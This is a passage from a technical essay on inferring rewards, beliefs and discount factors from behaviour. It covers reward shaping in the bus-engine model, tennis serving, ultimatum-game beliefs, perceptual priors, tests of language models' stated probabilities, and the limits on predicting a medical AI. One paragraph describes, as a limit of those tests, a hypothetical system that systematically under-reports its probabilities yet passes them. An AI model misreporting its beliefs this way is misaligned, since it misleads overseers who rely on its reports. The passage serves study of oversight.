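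The 211 is only a rough count. It includes 200 transition probabilities, but only 180 of them are free, because the probabilities for each state and action must add up to one. It also includes only ten rewards, on the assumption that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state. If the observer doesn't know those rewards, there are 20 unknown rewards and 201 free unknowns in total.

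Rust's assumptions greatly reduce the number. In the 90-band version, two probabilities describe how mileage builds up and two numbers describe the costs. If Zurcher's expectations were accurate, the probabilities can be estimated from the odometer readings, so only the costs have to be inferred from his replacement decisions.

### Why a whole family of rewards gives the same behaviour

Now suppose that the observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and wants only the reward. In the ten-state example he has 20 rewards to find and 10 choice probabilities to find them from. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this count to explain why one number per state stays free. The free numbers enter in a definite way. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

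$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Machine-learning researchers call this **potential-based reward shaping**. It subtracts $h(s)$ from the reward in the current state $s$ and adds the discounted expected value of $h(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. The subtraction in the next state then cancels that addition. Only the subtraction for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every plan, so the differences in value between plans don't change.

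The algebra confirms this for the softmax. Suppose that under the new reward the value of each state is $V(s) - h(s)$. Then

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,[V(s') - h(s')] = Q(s,a) - h(s)$$

because the two sums over $h(s')$ cancel. Every action in state $s$ loses the same amount $h(s)$. In the softmax formula, the factor $\exp\{-h(s)/\sigma\}$ therefore appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator, and drops out. The formula for $V$ gives back $V(s) - h(s)$, as supposed, and since the equation for $V$ has only one solution, this is the right one.

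With the discount factor and transitions fixed, shaping is also the only source of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that for each way of assigning values to the states, exactly one reward fits both those values and the observed policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with establishing this in economics in 2002. The result depends on the person's choices being somewhat random, because how often he takes a worse option indicates how much worse it is. Cao and colleagues observe that without this randomness, the reward could even be the same constant everywhere, since a constant reward makes every action optimal.

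Setting $h(s) = V(s)$ gives a member of the family that needs no estimation beyond the policy itself. The shaped reward becomes $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$, or $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ when $\sigma$ is 1. In the garage, the manager gets $-0.11$ for keeping a good engine, $-2.30$ for replacing it, and $-0.69$ for either action when the engine is worn. Under this reward every state has a value of zero, so he has no reason to think ahead. The reward fits any policy perfectly but explains nothing about engines. Yet Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a demonstrator who doesn't look ahead.

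### A new supplier

Now suppose the garage changes supplier, and the manager knows that the replacement engines arrive already worn. For the patient manager who expects slow wear, we can compare his actual costs with the trivial reward, keeping $\beta$ at 0.9 for both.

If his engine is worn, he will have a worn engine next month whatever he does, so only the immediate rewards matter. With his actual costs, replacing is worse than keeping by $2.49 - 1.04 = 1.45$. He replaces the engine with probability $1/(1+e^{1.45})$, or 19 per cent, and only when the unseen influences favour it. The trivial reward led to the same decisions as his actual costs before the change, but it still gives $-0.69$ for both actions. Under it, he would still replace a worn engine half the time, even though the replacement is also worn.

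The equivalence breaks down because $r_h(s,a)$ contains an average of $h$ over the old transition probabilities. In the deposit scheme, the manager keeps receiving refunds for good engines that no longer arrive. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell, who introduced shaping in 1999, made the reward depend also on the state the person reaches. The refund then depends on the new transitions, so the cancellation still works. An observer who infers a reward for each state and action can't make that correction, because he doesn't know which part of the reward is the refund.

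Robots trained on inferred rewards have the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained by a method that mixed the original dynamics into the reward failed completely. A second method separated the reward from a learned shaping term, and its ant developed a new crawling gait. That method's guarantee holds only if actions have deterministic results and the reward depends on the state alone. The engine problem doesn't meet the second condition because replacing an engine costs money, so the reward also depends on the action.

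### What it takes to recover the reward

Economists most often assume that they know the reward of one action, the **anchor action**, in every state. This fixes the one number per state that shaping leaves free, and the softmax formula then gives all the other rewards. Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang looked at readers deciding chapter by chapter whether to continue a serialised story. They assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing further from it, good or bad. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that knowing the average reward over several actions in each state would also be enough.

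A model with a wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour and still make very inaccurate predictions. Suppose an analyst assumes that ordinary maintenance costs nothing in either state, when upkeep on a worn engine costs 1.04. To reproduce the manager's behaviour, he has to conclude that replacing a good engine costs 1.82 but that replacing a worn one brings a benefit of 1.89. His model matches the 10 and 50 per cent exactly. But it predicts that with the new supplier the manager will replace 87 per cent of worn engines each month, when the true figure is 19 per cent.

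Assuming rational expectations removes the transition probabilities from the list of unknowns. Odometer readings make the assumption plausible for a maintenance superintendent with years of experience. But if good engines really wear out 20 per cent of the time, and the manager thinks it is 60, the analyst will put his costs at 2.49 and 1.04 instead of 3.07 and 1.62. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, without ever estimating the probabilities, make the same assumption implicitly. (Researchers have also gone the other way with tennis players, taking the wish to win as given and inferring the beliefs.)

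Analysts usually fix the discount factor in advance as well. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can identify it, given rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. A simpler restriction than theirs illustrates how this might work in the garage. If good engines wear out 20 per cent of the time and the manager knows it, each value of $\beta$ implies a different ratio of $R$ to $c$. If an invoice showed that a new engine costs 2.4 times a month's upkeep on a worn one, the discount factor would have to be 0.9. This inference fails if the manager also minds the disruption of taking a bus off the road, because the ratio of prices is then not the ratio of $R$ to $c$.

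Instead of assuming more about the person, an observer can watch him in a second environment. Cao and colleagues suppose that the reward stays the same while the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. A wrong reward can survive both sets of observations only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term for the old environment that is also a shaping term for the new one. Writing the new environment's quantities with a tilde, that requires functions $h$ and $k$ with

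$$h(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') = k(s) - \tilde\beta \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,k(s')$$

for every state and action. If this holds only when $h$ or $k$ is constant, the two policies identify the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour in these models.

The change of supplier meets this condition. Keeping a worn engine has the same result under both suppliers, so $h$ and $k$ must be equal for worn engines. Given that, the result of keeping a good engine implies that they are also equal for good ones. Replacing a worn engine leads to a good one under the old supplier and a worn one under the new, so the equation holds only if $h$ is the same for good and worn engines. An observer who sees the manager replace 19 per cent of worn engines under the new supplier can therefore reject the trivial reward, which implied 50 per cent, and the analyst's misjudged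 costs, which implied 87 per cent.

The observer still has to assume that the manager understands the new engines and that the manager's costs haven't changed. The second assumption would fail if the manager resented the new supplier. The environments must also differ enough, because, as Cao and colleagues point out, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are close to having other solutions. An observer who can design the environments doesn't have to wait for a change. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a procedure for choosing environments so that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

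A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. Suppose the garage will scrap every bus on a known date, whatever the condition of its engine. In the final month, the manager has no later costs to consider, so the share of worn engines he replaces, 19 per cent, reveals the difference in immediate cost. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour up to such a date identifies the reward, again up to a constant. The person's reward must not change as the date approaches, and the observer must know what each final state is worth to that person.

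### Predictions that don't need the true reward

As with the commuter's raincoat, an observer may be able to predict the effect of a change without fully separating the beliefs, desires and rationality behind the behaviour. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, study which changes have the same predicted effect under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. In both a model of firms entering and leaving a market and a model of how farmers use land, they find that some questions about the effect of a change have a single answer and others don't.

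Van der Laan and colleagues show that removing an option is one of the safe cases, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Suppose the bus company forbids the manager to replace good engines. Good engines become slightly less valuable to him, because he can no longer replace one when he has an unrecorded reason to, so he also replaces fewer worn ones. With his actual costs, the replacement rate for worn engines falls from 50 to 47 per cent. The trivial reward and every other reward in the family also give 47 per cent. But the short-sighted manager, who replaced the same engines before the ban, would stay at 50 per cent, so predicting the new rate requires the right discount factor, though not knowledge of the reward.

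Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the observer can compare the values of two policies. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given starting point, so it cancels when the observer subtracts one value from the other. If the engine starts out worn, and leaving aside the unseen influences, a policy of never replacing engines has a value of $-10.38$ under the manager's actual costs, and a policy of replacing them exactly when they are worn has a value of $-5.90$. Under the trivial reward, the values are $-6.93$ and $-2.45$. The difference is 4.48 both times, so the observer can tell the bus company which policy serves the manager's aims better, and by how much, without knowing those aims. He can't in general do this for a world with different transitions or for a manager with a different discount factor.

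When equivalent rewards give different answers, the observer can still report the range of those answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that when the answer is a single number, the possible values form an interval, and they explain how to compute its ends. For the new supplier, with no restriction on rewards, a suitable choice of $h$ can produce any replacement rate for worn engines between 0 and 100 per cent. If the observer assumes only that a new engine costs the manager at least as much as a month's upkeep on a worn one, the rate can't exceed 50 per cent.

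## Tennis serves, ultimatum offers and perceptual judgements, where one part is known or measured

Most studies of Zurcher's garage assume that his expectations were accurate and infer his costs. In a competitive game, everybody knows what the players want, so their choices should instead reveal what they believe. Rawat and Rust use the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In other settings, a researcher can ask people what they believe, or measure some part of their judgement separately.

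### Serving to win

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that professionals want to win and studied where they aim their serves. Their data come from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers record whether each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body. The main analysis covers ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves in each. One player serves for a whole game, which he wins by taking at least four points and at least two more than his opponent. Because he can only win or lose the game, a server who prefers winning should choose the serve that gives him the best chance of it, whatever his attitude to risk.

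A version with two directions shows what his choices reveal. Suppose he thinks that he has a chance $b_L$ of winning if he serves left and $b_R$ if he serves right. With unseen influences of size $\sigma$, as in the commuter's case, he serves left with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_L-b_R)/\sigma}}$$

If he serves left 60 per cent of the time, $b_L - b_R$ must be about $0.4\sigma$. This difference is 4 percentage points if $\sigma$ is 0.1, and 0.4 percentage points if it is 0.01. His choices also do not determine the level of his beliefs, since beliefs of 0.70 and 0.66 lead to the same serves as beliefs of 0.50 and 0.46.

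Anderson and colleagues therefore use the results of the points as well. For each direction, they estimate the chance that the serve lands in and the chance that the server then wins the rally, allowing both to vary with the score and with where he has recently served. They estimate one set of chances from the results alone. They then fit a second set to both the results and the serves, assuming that the server does the best he can given those chances. They interpret the second set as his beliefs, and any gap between the two sets as his error.

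The first set suggests that the players could do better. If a server mixes his directions well, each one he uses should give him the same chance of winning, because otherwise he would gain by using the best one more. But Murray won 82 per cent of his service games against Djokovic when he opened with a serve to the left, and 50 per cent when he opened with one to the body. If Djokovic didn't adapt, Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against him from 71 to about 92 per cent by choosing the best direction at every stage. Small gains on each point add up over a game, so a server who improves from 50 to 55 per cent on each point goes from 50 to 62.3 per cent on the game. Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to mistaken beliefs, not to an inability to choose well given those beliefs.

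How mistaken the beliefs look depends on what, exactly, the server is trying to win. He might be maximising his chance on the present serve, on the point (which allows him a second serve after a fault) or on the whole game. Each assumption yields its own set of inferred beliefs, and these imply the following chances of winning a service game:

| Server and receiver | Games he actually won | Beliefs if he plays for the serve | Beliefs if he plays for the point | Beliefs if he plays for the game |
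|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 71.5% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

The players in the last column look far too pessimistic because the game-length model generally gives unseen influences very little effect. A player almost unaffected by such influences would always serve in the direction he thinks best. These players use all three directions, so the model can fit them only if the three seem almost equally good to them, which it achieves by attributing to them a lower opinion of their serves in general. Anderson and colleagues compare the models using a standard criterion that trades fit against complexity. They prefer the game-length model for one pairing, the point-length model for four and the serve-length model for three.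 A purely descriptive model does better than all of these in the remaining two pairings.

With accurate beliefs, Federer would win 87.0 per cent of his service games against Djokovic by playing each point as well as possible, 87.7 per cent by planning for the whole game, and 82.3 per cent by thinking only about the present serve. The first two strategies do almost equally well, yet the beliefs inferred from the point-length and game-length models differ widely. To recover a player's beliefs, a researcher must therefore know both that he wants to win and how far ahead he plans, which is a fact about his planner.

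The server may also know things that aren't in the data, such as that his shoulder is sore. Anderson and colleagues accept this, and reply that their strategies would raise his average chance of winning even though they use less information than he has. That supports the claim that he could serve better, but it doesn't show which of his beliefs is wrong.

Not all studies find that win rates differ with the direction of the serve. *Nash at Wimbledon*, which draws on half a million serves, could not reject the hypothesis that men win equally often whichever direction they serve. Anderson and colleagues think earlier studies missed the differences largely because they ignored where the player had served before. In their own tests on individual points, they reject equal chances of winning for nine of the ten pairings, but for only two when they leave out previous serves.

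### Asking proposers what they expect

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer who offers half may care about fairness, or may be selfish and afraid of being refused. Experimenters usually choose between these explanations by making an assumption about what proposers expect, for instance that they know the true acceptance rates. Manski recommended asking people for their probabilities instead and treating the answers as data. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter did this in repeated two-player games and found that players were more likely to make the best reply to their stated beliefs than to beliefs that an analyst inferred from earlier rounds.

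Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, applied the idea to a representative Dutch internet panel instead of the usual students. The 377 proposers chose among eight ways to divide 1,000 points, worth 10 euros. An equal split was not an option, so each proposer had to offer either more or less than half. The 335 responders said, for each possible offer, whether they would accept it, and the analysis excluded 13 whose answers followed no pattern. After choosing, half of the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, and the other half estimated how many would reject it. Nobody was paid for accuracy.

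Acceptance peaked near an even split of the 1,000 points. Only 5 per cent of responders would accept an offer of nothing and 32 per cent would accept 300 points, but 93 per cent would accept 450. The rate fell for higher offers, to 55 per cent for all 1,000, because many responders rejected offers that favoured them too much. Many proposers expected this decline but misjudged the rates. The next table compares the actual rates with the beliefs that the model attributes to a proposer in its reference group, after correcting for the wording of the question.

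| Points offered | Proposers who offered this | Actual acceptance | Estimated belief | Expected points at the actual rate | Expected points at the believed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 32% | 42% | 222 | 293 |
| 450 | 39% | 93% | 54% | 513 | 299 |
| 550 | 53% | 92% | 59% | 412 | 265 |

More than half the proposers gave away 550 and kept 450. To infer preferences from such offers, Bellemare and colleagues use a utility function in which a person may dislike being behind or being ahead:

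$$v = y_{\text{self}} - \alpha_1 \max(y_{\text{other}} - y_{\text{self}}, 0) - \beta_1 \max(y_{\text{self}} - y_{\text{other}}, 0) - \cdots$$

Here the $y$'s are the two players' points, and the omitted terms contain the squares of the same differences. We can leave out the squares and assume that the proposer doesn't mind being behind, so $\alpha_1$ is zero. If she knows the actual acceptance rates, offering 550 instead of 450 lowers her payoff by about 100 points on average, and she will do it only if $\beta_1$ is at least 1.1. If she holds the beliefs in the table, she expects it to lower her payoff by 34 points, and a $\beta_1$ of 0.63 is enough. A researcher who assumes her expectations are accurate will therefore overestimate how much she dislikes being ahead.

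The full estimates move in the same direction. In the *Supplement to "Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population"* (2008), the proposers' average $\beta_1$ is 1.314 when the model uses their stated beliefs and 3.117 when it assumes accurate ones. Their average $\alpha_1$ rises from 0.297 to 0.642. Responders face no uncertainty, and their estimates change much less, with $\beta_1$ going from 1.742 to 1.901. Assuming accurate beliefs also changes the curvature, so that proposers appear to mind the first few points of advantage a great deal and each further point less, though that part of the estimate is imprecise.

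The dictator game provides a test, because there the recipient can't refuse and the giver's expectations no longer matter. Bellemare and colleagues took the preferences they had estimated from the ultimatum game and used them to predict the offers of a separate group of about 260 dictators:

| Points given by dictators | Actual | Predicted with stated beliefs | Predicted with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
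| 0 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 450 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 550 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |

This is strong evidence against the particular model in which proposers have accurate beliefs. It is weaker evidence that proposers acted on their stated beliefs, because some other set of beliefs might predict the dictators' choices equally well.

Some of the remaining assumptions concern the answers. People who answered in terms of acceptances gave lower figures than people who answered in terms of rejections. In the fitted model, the gap between the two wordings is 22 percentage points for an offer of 300 and 6 percentage points for an offer of 450. The model assumes that the true belief lies exactly halfway between them, which the stated beliefs alone can't confirm. People were asked after they had decided, so the question couldn't influence their offer, but someone who has just given away 550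 points may find it convenient to think that a lower offer would have failed.

The utility function also leaves out motives, so a responder who rejects 150 points because the offer insults him is classed as someone who dislikes getting less than the proposer. *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2007) uses a separate model for responders that distinguishes a dislike of unequal outcomes from a reaction to what the proposer seemed to intend. It found that the balance between the two depends on the responder's social and economic background.

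### One estimate from two priors

Psychologists who model perception face a similar problem with three unknowns: what a person expects to see, how noisy her senses are, and which errors she most wants to avoid. Suppose a driver is judging the distance to the car in front. Before she looks, she expects it to be about 10 metres away, and her prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. Her eyes give her a reading $x$, which is the true distance plus normal noise of variance $n$. By Bayes' rule, her posterior is also normal, with

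$$\text{mean} = wx + (1-w)\,10, \qquad \text{variance} = 4(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{4}{4+n}$$

The thicker the fog, the larger $n$ is and the more she relies on her prior.

If she wants to minimise her average squared error, her best estimate is the posterior mean. But overestimating the distance is the more dangerous mistake. The LINEX loss, which is roughly linear for large errors on one side and exponential on the other, allows for that. For an error $d$, the estimate minus the truth, it is

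$$L(d) = e^{ad} - ad - 1$$

With the asymmetry $a$ set to 0.5, an overestimate of 4 metres costs 4.39 and an underestimate of 4 metres costs 1.14. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best estimate,

$$\hat{s} = -\frac{1}{a}\log E\left[e^{-as} \mid x\right]$$

where $s$ is the true distance. For a normal posterior, this equals the posterior mean minus $a/2$ times the posterior variance. In the driver's case,

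$$\hat{s} = wx + (1-w)\,10 - 0.25 \times 4(1-w) = wx + (1-w)\,9$$

That is exactly the estimate of a second driver who minimises squared error but expects the car to be 9 metres away. In general, the asymmetric loss moves the effective prior mean by $a/2$ times the prior variance, here by 1 metre. For a reading of 12 metres, the calculation goes as follows:

| Noise variance | First driver's posterior mean | Her correction for the asymmetric loss | Her estimate | Estimate with a prior mean of 9 and squared error |
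|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | −0.20 | 11.40 | 11.40 |
| 4 | 11.0 | −0.50 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| 12 | 10.5 | −0.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 |

The drivers agree on every reading at every noise level, so testing them in more kinds of fog would not tell them apart. This agreement depends on the prior being normal. With a smooth prior of another shape, a driver who minimises squared error can closely imitate the first driver when noise is low, but not at every noise level, so varying the fog would in principle distinguish them. In practice this might take many trials, because at low noise the difference between them shrinks with the cube of the noise variance.

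An experimenter can also change what the drivers expect by training them both on distances with a mean of 10 and a variance of 16. If they learn this distribution correctly, the second driver behaves as if the mean were 10. The first behaves as if it were 6, because the larger variance increases her correction to 4 metres. Alternatively, the experimenter can pay the drivers more for a smaller squared error. If the first driver adopts minimising this error as her goal, her effective prior mean rises from 9 to 10, while the second driver's stays at 9. The experimenter has to assume that the drivers learn the distribution in the first experiment and adopt the goal in the second.

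*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors (2024)* reports that prior uncertainty and sensory noise are also hard to separate in models of this kind, since behaviour depends largely on the weight each receives. If one driver has a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 4, and another has 9 and 9, both give their reading a weight of one half. The second driver's estimates would vary more from trial to trial, with a variance of 2.25 against 1 for the first. But if reporting the estimate adds a variance of 2.25 for the first driver and 1 for the second, the total is 3.25 for both and their responses have the same distribution.

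In that study's simulated data, fixing one of the two quantities at its true value made the estimate of the other considerably more accurate. With real people, an experimenter could measure the noise in a separate task, for example by showing the driver two cars, one 2 metres farther away than the other, and asking which is farther. She would be right 76 per cent of the time if the noise variance were 4, and 68 per cent if it were 9. The measurement is useful only if her eyes are equally noisy in both tasks.

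Researchers often assume a particular loss and infer the rest. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function (2025)* treats a person's perception of a probability as an estimate from a noisy internal signal. It assumes squared-error loss and uses behaviour to infer both the prior and how the signal encodes probabilities. A researcher who made the same assumption about the first driver would conclude that she expects the car to be 9 metres away.

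### Paying for honest answers

Researchers can also ask people what they believe, but answering is itself an action, and people may have reasons to give one answer rather than another. Economists try to design payments that reward honest answers. In one common scheme, a person states a probability $r$ for an event and receives $100(1-(1-r)^2)$ dollars if it happens, or $100(1-r^2)$ dollars if it doesn't. Someone who maximises her expected payment does best by reporting exactly the probability she believes.

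Suppose she dislikes risk, and $x$ dollars are worth $\sqrt{x}$ to her. If she thinks the event has probability 0.8, an honest report would earn her $96 if it happens and $36 if it doesn't. She does better to report 0.74, which earns $93 or $45. A person who believes 0.74 and doesn't mind risk would give the same answer. The experimenter can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets for a single prize. There are then only two outcomes, as in a tennis game, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect her report if she maximises expected utility. But tickets don't solve the problem of state-dependent utility. If a prize is worth twice as much to Mr Smith when his wife lives, and he gives her an even chance of living, he will report a probability of 2/3, the same figure that his bets implied.

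In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that studies of human beliefs usually make an assumption like this about preferences, and that asking people about their beliefs can change what they do afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues did not pay proposers for their answers, citing two studies in which payment made no significant difference to the answers. Without payment, a proposer has no financial reason to lie, but also no financial reason to think hard.

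### Stated probabilities and decisions in language models

A language model will give a probability whenever asked, but the number may be unrelated to anything else the model does. Yamin and colleagues looked for ways to test for a connection without assuming a utility function. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, so that neither answer could influence the other, they asked the models to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The tests covered heart disease, diabetes and the causes of fever and crying in children, with 200 cases for each and five repetitions. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

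The first test is whether a model's decisions carry information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of a condition for every patient in a group, but diagnoses the condition in half of them. If 50 per cent of the diagnosed patients turn out to have it, against 10 per cent of the others, the model's decisions separate the sick from the healthy better than its stated probability does. An agent who acted on a belief of 30 per cent for every patient could not achieve that. The second test is whether, as the stated probability rises, decisions shift consistently towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill.

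All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first test, though by different amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by about 5 per cent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning level. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction, six were compatible with a weak shift, and Llama on the fever cases violated the condition. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but useful summaries of what drives their decisions.

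Even these tests need a restriction on utility. Yamin and colleagues let it depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the description of the patient. Without this restriction, they could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent likes whichever action it takes in response to each description, and beliefs would play no part.

They also prove that passing both tests shows only that the decisions match those of some nearly rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. An agent that doesn't hold them can pass too. Suppose a system diagnoses a condition whenever it puts the probability above 0.4, which makes sense if a missed case is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, but always reports half that probability. The reported figures contain the same information as the real ones and rise and fall with them, so the system passes both tests if an honest version would.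 An observer who trusts the reports sees it diagnose the condition whenever the figure exceeds 0.2, and concludes that it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Medical records could show that the reported probabilities are too low, but the records would be the same for an honest system that underestimated illness and did give missed cases that weight.

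## A medical AI whose goal is known but whose beliefs are not

An observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do, even knowing what it wants and that it always chooses what it believes is the best way to get it. Bellot and colleagues study this problem for AI systems under assumptions that favour the observer. The AI always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its beliefs. The observer sees how much utility each decision produces. The AI is also **grounded**, meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it, as they might be after long training there. The observer doesn't know what the AI believes would happen in other settings.

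### Two models of the same patients

A **structural causal model** has a formula for calculating each variable from other variables and hidden influences, and it assigns probabilities to the hidden influences. An **intervention** replaces one formula with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Observing a value can therefore have different implications from setting it. For example, seeing smoke is evidence of fire, but producing smoke with a machine isn't (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Bellot and colleagues use a structural causal model to represent the AI's beliefs, without claiming that anything inside the AI looks like one.

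In the example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Treatment 0 cures 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 cures 60 per cent, so the AI settles on treatment 1 after trying both often enough for the observer to learn how they perform.

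Now suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The AI might have either of these two models:

| Kind of patient | Natural blood pressure | Treatments that cure, without the second drug | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
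| 2 | level 0 | only 1 | neither | only 0 |
| 3 | level 0 | only 0 | only 1 | only 0 |
| 4 | level 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | level 0 | neither | only 1 | only 0 |
| Cured by treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Cured by treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models agree on everything the observer has seen, but with the second drug, treatment 1 is better under the first model and treatment 0 is better under the second. The observer can't tell which model is right from the patients whose blood pressure is naturally at level 1. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients and treatment 0 cures half, but they may differ from the others in ways that also affect recovery, and the observer has never seen the others at level 1.

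### When behaviour rules out a decision

The **preference gap** is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the AI's model of the new setting. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.6 under the first model and −0.4 under the second.

The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients who are at level 1 anyway, so treatment 1 still cures all of them and treatment 0 still cures half. The AI could believe anything about the other 60 per cent. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is lowest if the AI believes that treatment 1 would cure none of them and treatment 0 would cure all of them. Treatment 1 would then cure 0.4 of all patients and treatment 0 would cure 0.8, a gap of −0.4. The gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is lowest if the AI believes the reverse. Treatment 0 would then cure 0.2 of all patients and treatment 1 would cure everyone,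 a gap of −0.8. Since both minimums are negative, the observer can't exclude either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI **weakly predictable** in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out all but one. (With two treatments these come to the same thing.) Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention fixes some variables at $z$ and the AI sees information $c$ about the case, such as the patient's age. For each decision $d$, the observer's records from the original setting supply three numbers: the share $k_d$ of cases that had the information $c$ and were already at $z$, the average utility $y_d$ in those cases, and the share $u_d$ of all cases that were not at $z$. With utility measured from 0 to 1, he can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if, for some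 other decision $d$,

$$\frac{k_d\,y_d}{k_d+u_d} > \frac{k_{d^*}\,y_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{k_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the least the AI could expect from $d$, and the right side is the most it could expect from $d^*$.

If the AI sees nothing about the case, both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

$$k_d\,y_d + k_{d^*}(1-y_{d^*}) > 1$$

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, and a proportion $p$ of patients are already at level 1, the cure rates among those patants must differ by more than $(1-p)/p$. In the example $p$ is 0.4, so they would have to differ by more than 1.5, which is impossible. But if 90 per cent of patients were already at level 1, a difference of just over 11 percentage points would be enough. With cure rates of 80 and 60 per cent among them, the better treatment would cure at least 72 per cent of all patients on the second drug and the other at most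 64 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose the second treatment.

The observer can predict less if he doesn't know exactly what will change. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI learns only that something has altered the patients' blood pressure, its preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1, whatever it did before. Suppose instead that the AI moves to an older population, and it and the observer both know that 90 per cent of these patients are at level 1. For patients at that level, the preference gap is guaranteed to be at least −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and at least −1 for the reverse.

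### What the AI believes about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can show that an AI considers its own decisions unfair. They adapt a definition by Kusner and colleagues, under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have served them equally well had they belonged to a different group. Suppose a treatment cures 70 per cent of women. Nobody can observe how the same women would have fared as men, so the AI could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered. The imagined recovery rate minus the actual one can therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero, so behaviour can never prove that the AI thinks a decision unfair, nor can it show that the AI thinks a decision nearly fair, because the range is always 1 wide.

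They also consider a definition of discrimination that compares the effects of setting a person's group to one value or the other while holding other characteristics fixed. Behaviour narrows the range of possible beliefs about this effect, but their formula implies that the range always includes zero.

Behaviour tells an observer more about harm. A treatment harms a patient, on the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, if it fails and the alternative would have worked. Because treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, a grounded AI must believe that giving everyone treatment 0 would harm at least 20 per cent of them. From these two rates alone, the AI could believe that the figure is as high as 60 per cent. (The limits printed in the paper are for a different quantity, the share of patients whom both treatments would cure. The figures here come from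 its definition of harm.)

### Weakening and strengthening the assumptions

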